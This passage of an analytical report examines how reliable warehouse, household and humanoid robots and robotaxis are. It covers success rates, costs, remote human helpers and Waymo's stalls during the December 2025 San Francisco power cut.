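Amazon made its robots useful largely by limiting which items they handle. It designed Vulcan to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse, and a person checks each item before it enters the system, removing liquids and anything already damaged. Aaron Parness, who leads the work at Amazon, says in Tech Economy that if Vulcan had to handle every item, "it would never happen." The picking version also uses software to decide which items to leave alone, according to Progressive Grocer's *Amazon Introduces 1st Robot With Sense of Touch*.

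A person still does the task that Dex-Net demonstrated, picking items out of mixed plastic totes to feed the stowing robots. One person supplies three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour. People stowing by hand on the same floor averaged 243 an hour each, so one person and three robots do the work of nearly three people.

The equipment around the robot removes other difficulties. A rack of 32 waiting items lets Vulcan choose one that fits the space available, and a separate machine turns the item the right way round before the arm takes it. That machine needs to succeed only 98% of the time, because it can try again. Brightpick (2026) sells picking robots that travel on a grid above the shelves and pick straight from open totes. The company claims over a billion picks in live use but acknowledges that robots can't yet pick every product.

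Suction made grasping much simpler, since a cup needs only one good surface. But it can pull boxes open and crease book covers, so Amazon's Vulcan robot stows items by holding them gently between two paddles. Vulcan does its picking with a suction cup, and Amazon says it uses a camera to check that the cup takes only the right item.

Years of production data helped with the remaining problems. Wang and colleagues found that image models trained on general pictures predicted pick success less well than a simple model built on features chosen by Amazon's engineers. An image model did better only after further training on pictures from Amazon's warehouses, although 1% of those pictures gave most of the benefit. For picking, at least, general visual training was useful but did not replace warehouse data. When collecting training data, Vulcan deliberately takes a riskier option than usual up to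 5% of the time.

### How much picking do people still do?

The best available indication is a forecast from about 2023 by the market research firm Interact Analysis, reported in IEN Europe's *According to Interact Analysis, 150k Picking Robots will be Installed by 2030*. Even with 150,000 robots in place by 2030, there would be only one for every 50 full-time workers who handle items at a fixed station. If each robot worked three shifts, the robots would do only about 6% as much work as those workers.

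Interact Analysis has since become more cautious. Automated Warehouse's *6 factors shape the future of robotic picking, says Interact Analysis* puts shipments at just over 3,000 robots in 2024 and forecasts nearly 27,000 for 2030. These figures exclude Amazon, so they aren't fully comparable with the earlier 50,000. Several million people do picking work, so robots outside Amazon probably did less than 1% of it in 2024.

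In more than 30 interviews, the firm found mostly commercial reasons for the delay. Interest rates were high, companies were building fewer warehouses, and robot prices had not fallen. Customers also worried that a supplier might fail or be bought, especially after Amazon absorbed much of Covariant. Reliability also affects cost, because robots that fail need people to supervise them. Around 2023, the firm assumed one supervisor for every three to five robots. If a supervisor is paid $20 an hour, this adds $4 to $6.70 to each robot's hourly cost, at least half of the $8 an hour that the robot in the break-even example could save if it never failed.

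A robot's working hours matter as much. Epoch AI estimates that a Stretch robot costs $300,000 to $500,000. At $400,000 over five years, the purchase price comes to about $40 an hour in a warehouse that runs one shift and about $13 in one that runs three. The Danish start-up ARLOG is developing a cheaper picking robot for single-shift businesses (Robotics & Automation News, *Danish startup ARLOG develops AI picking robots for AutoStore warehouses*, 2026).

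Some customers seem to be past that point. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a robot from the German company Sereact at MS Direct, a Swiss firm that ships 32 million items a year. The robot reportedly picks any product without training and paid for itself in nine months. If it replaced one worker per shift at $20 an hour, for two shifts a day, six days a week, it would have saved about $75,000 in that time. So the claim is plausible for a fairly cheap robot, or at Swiss wages, but it may not hold for a warehouse with one shift and low pay.

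Amazon now has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). BTW Media points out that the robot count is easy to misread because it combines very different machines, including the wheeled units that carry shelves to human pickers. Amazon expects to more than double its robot arms this year, but in October 2026 its Vulcan robot was still operating only in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg. Fortune (2025) had reported plans for more sites in 2026, but Amazon now plans to expand in 2027.

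Amazon unveiled another robot, a machine with several arms called Blue Jay, for same-day delivery sites in October 2025 after only about a year of development. It halted the project less than six months later, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, and confirmed that Blue Jay had been a prototype, which the company's early announcements had not made clear.

Amazon has also limited Vulcan's first use to the top and bottom rows of the pods, where people have to climb or crouch, rather than having it replace pickers. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, the people stowing the rest would work 4.5% faster and no longer need stepladders. A robot can do that job profitably while leaving its hardest items to a person, so Amazon can use Vulcan before it is almost perfectly reliable.

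## How dependable are household robots and humanoids?

Household robots get much less help than Amazon's picking robots, which Amazon made useful by choosing their items, building equipment around the robots and keeping people nearby. Epoch AI notes that a home changes constantly, and that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or moving the furniture. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the machine must work safely around children, pets, stairs, fragile things and hot appliances. A family also has no technician to repair a jammed hand.

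In other ways, homes are an easier setting for robots. A robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves time if its owner is out, so Epoch AI thinks it could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. Many mistakes, such as folding a towel badly, also do almost no harm.

Epoch AI suggests that robots with better than 90% reliability at laundry and cleaning would find a large market even at around $20,000 each. That is plausible for folding towels, where the owner would have to refold one in ten. But 90% would be far too low for handling wine glasses if each failure broke one. The reliability a household robot needs therefore depends on what it handles, and its maker has to decide which chores to leave out. Cooking is an obvious candidate, because a robot can't undo a burnt dinner and could start a fire.

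### Why did robot vacuums succeed?

According to Epoch AI, cleaning and lawn-mowing robots are already a $10 billion market, although each does only one narrow job. A robot vacuum can work well enough with a relatively low success rate because its failures usually do little harm. If it misses a patch of floor, it can try again the next day. If it has a one-in-five chance of missing a given patch on each daily run, independent of earlier runs, it will miss that patch three days in a row less than 1% of the time. It may never reach the floor under a low sofa, but the owner soon learns that. If it gets stuck on a cable, it stops, and the owner spends a minute freeing it.

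A robot vacuum is low, light and armless, so it can't fall on anyone or drop a plate. It also needs little precision to move around a room. Epoch AI notes that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. The success of robot vacuums is therefore weak evidence about how soon robots with hands will follow.

### What have robots achieved in measured trials?

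The best-documented results come from laundry, parcels and a handful of household chores.

| System and task | Amount tested | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | Not given | 95% | About a fifth on simple items | None reported |
| Physical Intelligence, harder clothes such as jeans | Not given | 75% | A tenth or less | None reported |
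| Physical Intelligence, "Robot Olympics" tasks | Not given | 52% on average | About a fifth when using a key | None reported |
| DYNA-1, napkins | More than 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% | None |
| DYNA, towels for commercial clients | More than 200,000 in three months | 99% accepted | Not given | Not given |
| Figure, parcels in 2025 | Just under 900 in an hour | About 95% | A quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate | None |
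| Figure, three chores in unfamiliar homes in 2026 | 420 attempts | 56% | Not given | Any safety intervention counted as a failure |

Physical Intelligence, a start-up, develops general AI models for robots, mostly two-armed machines with simple grippers. Its robot failed five times as often on jeans and other difficult clothes as on T-shirts, so its success rate on a household's laundry would depend heavily on the mix of clothes.

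In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson posted the "Robot Olympics", 15 everyday challenges such as opening a door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months.

Holson's forecast was too cautious, but a robot could complete a challenge without being able to do it dependably. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data, and the company did not try to make the robots as reliable as possible. The results are strong evidence that robots can now learn new skills quickly. They also show how a forecaster could underestimate how soon robots will demonstrate a task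 and still overestimate how soon they will be ready to deploy.

DYNA Robotics, another start-up, has concentrated on doing one task for a long time. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes a pair of arms that took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. About five of the 850 napkins went wrong. The length of the run is as impressive as the success rate, because other models often get into states from which they can't recover, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). The reported speed of 60% of a human's looks generous, though, because the arms took 102 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would need about a minute for four folds.

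DYNA's towel-folding robots are in commercial use. heise online reports that the company's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses. DYNA's 200,000 towels went to ten clients, so a 1% rejection rate means about two bad towels a day for each client, which someone can refold in a minute. Reliability of 99% is enough for this work because the towels are uniform and a bad fold does no harm.

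Figure, which makes humanoids, had its robot turn parcels on a conveyor so that a scanner could read their labels. Futurism reports that the robot took just over four seconds per parcel and turned 95% of the labels the right way, which means it got about 45 wrong every hour. Epoch AI estimates that a worker would be four times faster, but that is probably too high because the worker would have to handle almost one parcel a second.

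In May 2026, Figure streamed three newer robots doing similar work, with each taking over when another needed to recharge. They handled 249,560 parcels in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. About a day into the run, Figure reported more than 28,000 parcels with no failures, according to The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). But Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes a critic who saw parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. Figure was evidently counting only breakdowns as failures. If the 2025 error rate had continued, the robots would have misplaced about 12,500 parcels during the run.

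### How does practice raise a robot's success rate?

Robots that only imitate people tend to drift into positions that no demonstration covered. According to Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), it is fairly easy to get such a robot to succeed half the time and very hard to get it to succeed every time. The company's method, called Recap, adds coaching and practice:

1. The robot learns a task from human demonstrations.
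2. It attempts the task itself. In some attempts, a person takes over after a mistake and shows it how to recover. People also judge whether each attempt succeeded.
3. A second network, called a value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes.
4. If an action improves that prediction enough, the software labels it as good. The robot trains on both good and bad actions, with their labels, and in use the software asks it for good ones.

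The value function helps trace a failure to its cause. If a robot making espresso grips the coffee holder at the wrong angle, the problem appears only when the holder won't fit into the machine. Because the value function predicts a worse outcome as soon as the grip goes wrong, the robot learns to correct the grip instead of the insertion.

Practice roughly halved failures on the hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of espressos and difficult garments the robot completed per hour. Success rates rose above 90% for everything except the hardest garment, a button-up shirt. For box assembly, each round of practice used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so a round could take up to 160 hours of robot time.

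Halving a robot's failure rate adds only 0.3 nines, so gaining one full nine takes more than three halvings. The company also tested each robot in the setting where it had practised, so a 90% success rate at one espresso machine might not carry over to another.

The company's longer runs are encouraging but too short to show more. One robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and a third assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. Even 59 perfect boxes in a row would support a success rate of only about 95%, and the robot sometimes had to refold a box.

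Since then, Physical Intelligence has mostly reported broader abilities. In March 2026 it announced a memory system for tasks that last more than ten minutes. Its later model π0.7 matched the company's specialised models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes, according to Live in the Future. One model that replaces several specialists is cheaper to maintain, but matching their performance does not improve reliability. Generalist AI, a competitor, trains its models on large amounts of real-world robot data, but Epoch AI's description of that approach gives no success rate.

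### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's 2026 video *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. They hang up clothes, take out the trash and make the bed together. A viewer might conclude that such robots are nearly ready for sale.

That September, Figure published a much more informative test of its next model, Helix 2.5. The robot worked in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. It completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, in a blind evaluation, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the three chores:

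- **Tidying a living room.** The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each.
- **Folding towels.** The four corners of each towel had to lie within an inch of one another, and the robot had three minutes per towel.
- **Making a bed.** The robot had a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet, which had to end up smooth.

Figure fixed the rules in advance and gave no credit for partial success, which makes the score more trustworthy but also harsher than many owners would be. To tidy rooms at the average success rate of 56%, the robot would need to succeed with about 96% of individual toys. A parent might be happy with a robot that left one toy on the floor, but would care much more about whether the other 44% of attempts included worse failures, such as knocking over a lamp.

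Figure also tested the same model without pretraining on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That model succeeded 9% of the time, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Pretraining increased successes sixfold but only halved failures, from 91% to 44%. The robot still has less than half a nine of reliability, and Figure would have to cut its failures more than fourfold to reach 90%.

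Progress could be quick, because Index is growing fast. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that more than 86,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. 爱范儿 reports that performance improved predictably as Figure added pretraining data. However, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out that the robot had already trained on these three chores elsewhere, so the test shows only that it can do familiar chores in new homes.

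### How well do humanoids work in factories?

A factory should suit a humanoid better than a home because the work repeats and engineers are nearby. In Figure's best-known pilot, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two robots worked ten-hour shifts, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Over 11 months they ran for more than 1,250 hours, equivalent to about six months of weekday shifts for one robot. Their only job was loading sheet-metal parts for welding, and they loaded more than 90,000.

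Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets for its robots: finish each cycle in 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and need no human intervention during a shift. Figure does not give the rates its robots achieved. At three parts per cycle, the reported totals work out to an average of one cycle every 150 seconds, although the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line.

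"No interventions" is also a much stricter target than "99% accuracy" if a person has to correct each mistake. A ten-hour shift at that pace has 240 cycles, so a robot that loaded 99% of them correctly would make two or three mistakes per shift. To get through nine shifts in ten without a mistake, it would need a success rate of about 99.96%.

BMW fitted extra safety barriers and partitions for the pilot, according to Market Business News, so the humanoid was not working freely among people. Centrum.cz adds that carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons between humanoids and human workers. BMW was satisfied enough to continue, though, and Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that the plant will next use Figure's robots to put parts in order for the production line.

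Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech admits its Walker S2 is only 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker at jobs such as stacking boxes. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027. A robot that is 40% as productive as a person could still match an eight-hour human shift by working for 20 hours. But the factory would have to run for those 20 hours, and a person currently has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks.

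UBTech planned to make 10,000 humanoids in 2026, after delivering 500 in 2025. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. The Economist's 2026 account of the industry, carried by the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, data collection or research. A robot can fall during a dance performance without ruining it, and a research robot usually has an engineer beside it. Growing shipments for these uses show strong interest and falling prices, but they don't show that the machines can work unattended.

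### Wear, batteries and falls

Even a robot with perfect software can have hardware failures, which more training data can't fix. At BMW, the forearm was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often. It holds a wrist that moves in three directions, along with the wrist's electronics and cables, in a small, hot space. For its next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

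Complex machines also have many parts that can fail. If a humanoid has 40 motors and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours of use, some motor will fail about every 250 hours. That is roughly once every four months at two hours of housework a day, or once every 12 or 13 days in a factory that uses the robot for 20 hours a day. The Economist expects humanoids to begin with low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, and this arithmetic supports that. But a factory can keep spare parts and a mechanic, while a family would have to send the robot away or wait for a repair visit.

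Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a wheeled humanoid, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent once per parcel at the pace of Figure's livestream would take nearly two years of nonstop work to reach that number. Figure's 200 hours without a hardware failure are far shorter and, by the rule for flawless trials, support a mean time between failures of only about 67 hours or more.

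Hands are especially difficult because they need many small, strong parts and a sense of touch. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands for NEO, a household humanoid made by 1X. The hands have tendons and touch sensors, and they can control how hard they grip. NEO should break fewer glasses with better hands, but Vargas notes that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

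A humanoid can fall when it loses power, so a worn battery or broken wire could cause it to fall on a child at home. Makers can reduce the risk of injury with lighter bodies. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft covering, whereas Tesla's Optimus weighs about 57 kilograms. The two are of similar height, so a falling NEO has about half the energy. Reflex's wheeled base avoids most of the balancing problem, but it cannot climb stairs.

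### What were buyers promised, and what do they get?

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjie Holson, September 2025 | His 15 robot challenges take years | No fixed date | Robots completed 11 within months, but not dependably |
| 1X, October 2025 | NEO reaches its first American buyers | 2026 | On sale with basic autonomy and remote operators |
| UBTech | Its humanoids reach 80% of human productivity | 2027 | 30% to 50% when it made the forecast |
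| Elon Musk | Tesla could make a million Optimus robots a year | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Minas Liarokapis, organiser of a humanoid olympiad | Dexterous humanoids take more than ten years to enter homes | Mid-2030s or later | Not yet due |

Jacobs's *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* reports Musk's production forecast and a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that humanoid robots are "just around the corner". Engineers in the same article were more cautious. Pras Velagapudi of Agility considered a robot butler out of reach because current systems are too unreliable for complex jobs. Liarokapis, quoted in Value the Markets' *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia*, expected humanoids to work in space before they worked in houses. The people with the boldest forecasts mostly sell robots or the chips inside them, but Holson's mistake shows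 that independent experts can be too pessimistic.

People may also be more optimistic about humanoids than about other machines. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst says that viewers assume more when they see a humanoid dance than when they see a robot arm dance. Their impression is even less reliable when they don't know that a person is controlling the robot. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that people remotely controlled part of the work of Tesla's Optimus robots as they served drinks at an event in October 2024, and that Musk did not mention this on stage.

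1X says openly that human operators help its household robot, NEO, which costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. NEO can do basic chores alone, and for anything harder, buyers can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset guides it. 1X blocks cooking entirely at first. In an early press trial, NEO was slow and unsteady even with a person controlling it throughout. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

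A year after orders opened, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as a robot that works under an operator's control. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots also depend on people. The company told Epoch AI's researchers or the public that its machines had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but that many unusual cases needed remote control.

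 By Epoch AI's account, those machines are also about ten times slower than a person.

NEO costs $499 a month, or about $16 a day. If its owner's time is worth $20 an hour, it has to save 49 minutes of work a day to pay for itself. Suppose each completed chore saves 15 minutes, and each failure adds five minutes of work to discover and clear up. A robot with Helix 2.5's success rate of 56% would then have to attempt about eight chores a day to break even, compared with about four at a success rate of 90%.

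That sum leaves out the cost of the operator's time. If an employee guides NEO through half of its chores, the chores get done, but the robot's own success rate may have improved very little. For buyers to judge, 1X would have to publish the minutes of operator time needed per hour of NEO's work and the share of chores NEO finishes alone.

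## How are robots deployed before they are reliable enough alone?

1X can sell NEO before it does most chores unaided because an employee can take over when the robot struggles, although this can't fix irreversible failures. The reliability threshold applies to the whole system, which includes the helpers, the building and the rules about where the machine may go. If a robot fails once in 100 tasks and a helper corrects 95% of those failures before they matter, the customer sees one failure in 2,000. The helper therefore raises reliability from two nines (99%) for the robot alone to about 3.3 nines (99.95%) for the system.

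### Changing the job instead of the robot

A company can narrow a robot's operating domain. Suppose a tenth of a machine's jobs are difficult, and it fails in 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest, or 0.59% overall. If its owner turns down the difficult jobs, the failure rate drops almost sixfold, a gain of about three-quarters of a nine with no change to the software. San Francisco now does something similar with robotaxis. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that the mayor's office thinks the cars work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones. The city therefore uses geofences, boundaries on a digital map, to keep them away from large events.

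Restricting robots to easy jobs works only if someone can recognise the difficult ones in advance. A power cut can make an easy street difficult while self-driving cars are already on it. Growth also undoes the restriction. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

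Companies can also adapt the workplace to the robots. Staples Canada removed the conveyors from its largest fulfilment centre outside Toronto and replaced them with robots, according to Epoch AI. The site handles nearly half of the company's national online orders. Thomas Brown of the contract manufacturer Jabil told Buntz (2026), in *The 2 a.m. problem*, that robots have succeeded where companies can standardise the environment. He added that a minor change to a product or production line can make such a system useless until engineers redevelop it.

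Keeping people out of a robot's reach makes the worst failure less harmful but doesn't make failures rarer. Amazon's Vulcan, which calls a person when it can't handle an item, works in a zone that people don't enter, so a badly aimed arm can damage stock but can't injure a worker. Other companies choose tasks in which failure does little harm. Jabil has a large fleet of inventory robots in shops. If one misreads a shelf, the shop has a wrong stock record until the next scan.

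A machine can also stop when its software detects a situation it may not be able to handle. Aurora's driverless trucks send a request to a remote specialist when they meet something like an unusual road closure. Aurora (2026) told US senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Stopping delays the delivery but avoids a possible crash, provided that the truck has somewhere safe to stop.

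### How many robots can one helper look after?

Suppose a robot does 600 tasks an hour and each failure takes a helper one minute to fix. At a 5% failure rate, the robot needs help 30 times an hour, so one helper can cover two robots. At 1%, the helper can cover ten robots, and at 0.1%, a hundred. If the helper earns $20 an hour, the help costs $10 per robot-hour at a 5% failure rate, $2 at 1%, and 20 cents at 0.1%.

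These are upper limits, because if two robots fail in the same minute, one has to wait. The table assumes that failures come at random, that rescue times vary randomly around one minute, and that a robot stands still until the helper has finished with it.

| Failure rate | Robots that fill one helper's time | Share of time each robot stands still | The same, with half as many robots |
|---|---|---|---|
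| 5% | 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 1% | 10 | 21% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 2% |

With a 1% failure rate and a helper who was always free, each robot would stand still 9% of the time. When ten robots share one helper, each stands still more than twice as long because it sometimes has to wait for help. Giving the helper fewer robots shortens the waits but leaves the helper idle more often, so the practical number of robots per helper is well below ten if the robots' time is valuable.

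Larger teams waste less. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies a standard formula for call centres, known as Erlang C, to remote helpers for cars. Let A be the average number of helpers that the requests would keep busy, and N the number on duty. Then the chance that a request has to wait is

X/(X + S), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A) and S is the sum of Aⁱ/i! for i from 0 to N − 1

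If one helper is busy 80% of the time with one-minute requests, the average wait is four minutes. If ten equally busy helpers share a queue, the average wait is 12 seconds, because somebody is usually about to finish. This is a strong reason to pool helpers instead of assigning each a few cars.

But a pool copes badly with overload. Suppose requests to those ten helpers double for an hour, from 8 to 16 a minute. They can answer only 10 a minute, so by the end of the hour 360 requests are waiting and a new request would wait 36 minutes. After demand returns to normal, the helpers need another three hours to clear the backlog.

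Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. The estimate uses the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, not the rate at which driverless cars request advice. About 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed an operator at once, the entire national staff could serve about one in eight.

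Demand for remote help can be uneven even on a normal day. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a system in which software simulates several ways the next few seconds could go and sends each simulation to a different helper. One car therefore creates several tasks at once, so the centre needs more staff than its average workload would require. They still found that remote centres would be much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that trucks could also share a smaller number of remote drivers, though trucks sometimes had to queue and demand varied through the working day. It suggests linking centres in different time zones to provide cover around the clock.

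### Advice and direct control

Remote assistance for self-driving cars ranges from answering a question to driving the car. Most commonly, the car's software sends camera images and a question, such as whether a road is closed, and a person answers it or draws a path. The software still controls steering and braking and can reject the suggestion. If the person steers the car directly, a slow or broken connection is much more dangerous.

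Most of what outsiders know about these operations comes from a US Senate inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. At a hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's remote helpers work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The companies' letters gave more detail.

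| Company | Where the helpers work | What they can do | How often they help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer questions and suggest paths | Confidential |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Advise, change the car's path, move it a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it | Question left out |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Advise only | "Varies" |
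| Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company | Several US centres | Assess a scene and suggest a path | Not given |

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this avoids the wait for someone to come and move the car. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

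According to Waymo's letter, about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time, about half of them in the Philippines. They supported more than 3,000 cars, which made 400,000 paid trips and drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so they could have given each trip an average of at most 106 seconds of help. If the cars averaged 15 mph, they drove for about 267,000 hours, and the helpers could have assisted for at most about 4% of that time, even if they were never idle.

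This rules out people in the Philippines secretly driving Waymo's cars, but we can infer little from it about how often the cars need advice. Helpers handled one request for every three miles driven if they were busy half the time and spent 15 seconds on each, or one for every 57 miles if they were busy a tenth of the time and spent a minute on each. Waymo keeps the real rate and its ratio of helpers to cars confidential.

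*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests means little because the car resolves most of them itself before anybody replies. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's plan. This figure would have dealt with the objection, and Waymo withheld it too.

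Markey's office also criticises the delay in signals to the Philippines, which is 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for Waymo's American centres. The extra tenth of a second matters little when remote staff only give advice, because they need seconds to look at the scene and reply, and the software keeps driving in the meantime. It could matter a lot if they controlled the car directly. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and says Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

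Bad advice from remote workers is a bigger concern. The companies say their software would reject unsafe instructions, but the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin in January was following a remote worker's wrong answer. A car often requests help because its software can't interpret the scene, and in those cases the software is also unlikely to recognize a wrong answer.

### Help for delivery robots and household robots

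Delivery robots already bring food to customers in several cities, and remote workers make some of these services affordable. Hindustan Times reports that some companies employ people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles. If a worker earns $5 an hour and oversees five vehicles, supervision costs $1 per vehicle per hour. A small robot on a pavement can usually wait for help without much danger, though it may block a wheelchair.

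When a 1X employee guides a household robot such as NEO through a chore, that person is occupied for the whole chore and can't look after other robots. One-to-one help therefore saves little labour. Goodall makes the same point about cars, where having one remote operator per vehicle cuts costs only if the operators are hired where wages are lower.

Remote control may still be worth paying for because robots can learn from the chores that people guide them through. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where remote-controlled robots practise in settings such as a mock convenience store. But a company that sells guided chores to collect data is still counting on the robots eventually working without guidance.

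Some problems need a person on site. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) notes that a remote operator can't move a cable off the floor or pick up an object too big for the robot's gripper. The study tested a system that assigns failures to remote or local helpers based on their skills and workload. The local helper is an employee in a warehouse and usually the customer in a home.

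### The San Francisco power cut

Sharing a few helpers fails when a whole fleet needs them at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote helper that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

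Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The surge caused the backlog, not the daily total. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, they would have averaged about 20 a minute. Twenty helpers could have kept up with that even if each crossing took a full minute, although the rest of the fleet needed help too.

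Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number of cars that were there. Waymo also points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of cases, but people had to retrieve the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63. The authority says stationary Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

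Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He is right that the staffing failed, but the design made staffing critical. Waymo had added the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small, and in a blackout it made hundreds of cars depend on the same queue. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over. In December the connection apparently worked but the answers were late, and some cars waited.

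In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that waiting for human advice affects how autonomous robotaxis are. Under the car industry's scale, a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver wouldn't pause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order in which helpers answered the cars may have mattered as well as how quickly they answered.

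Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in cars' requests for help at dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and its product director told city officials that cars there no longer need to contact a helper at dark lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This should prevent another such surge, but it won't help if an earthquake also blocks roads and brings down the phone network. In *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), Koopman says regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for backup remote staff. Zoox offers fewer robotaxis when its helpers are overloaded, which limits new demand but doesn't move cars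 that are already stuck.

### Other fleets that stopped together

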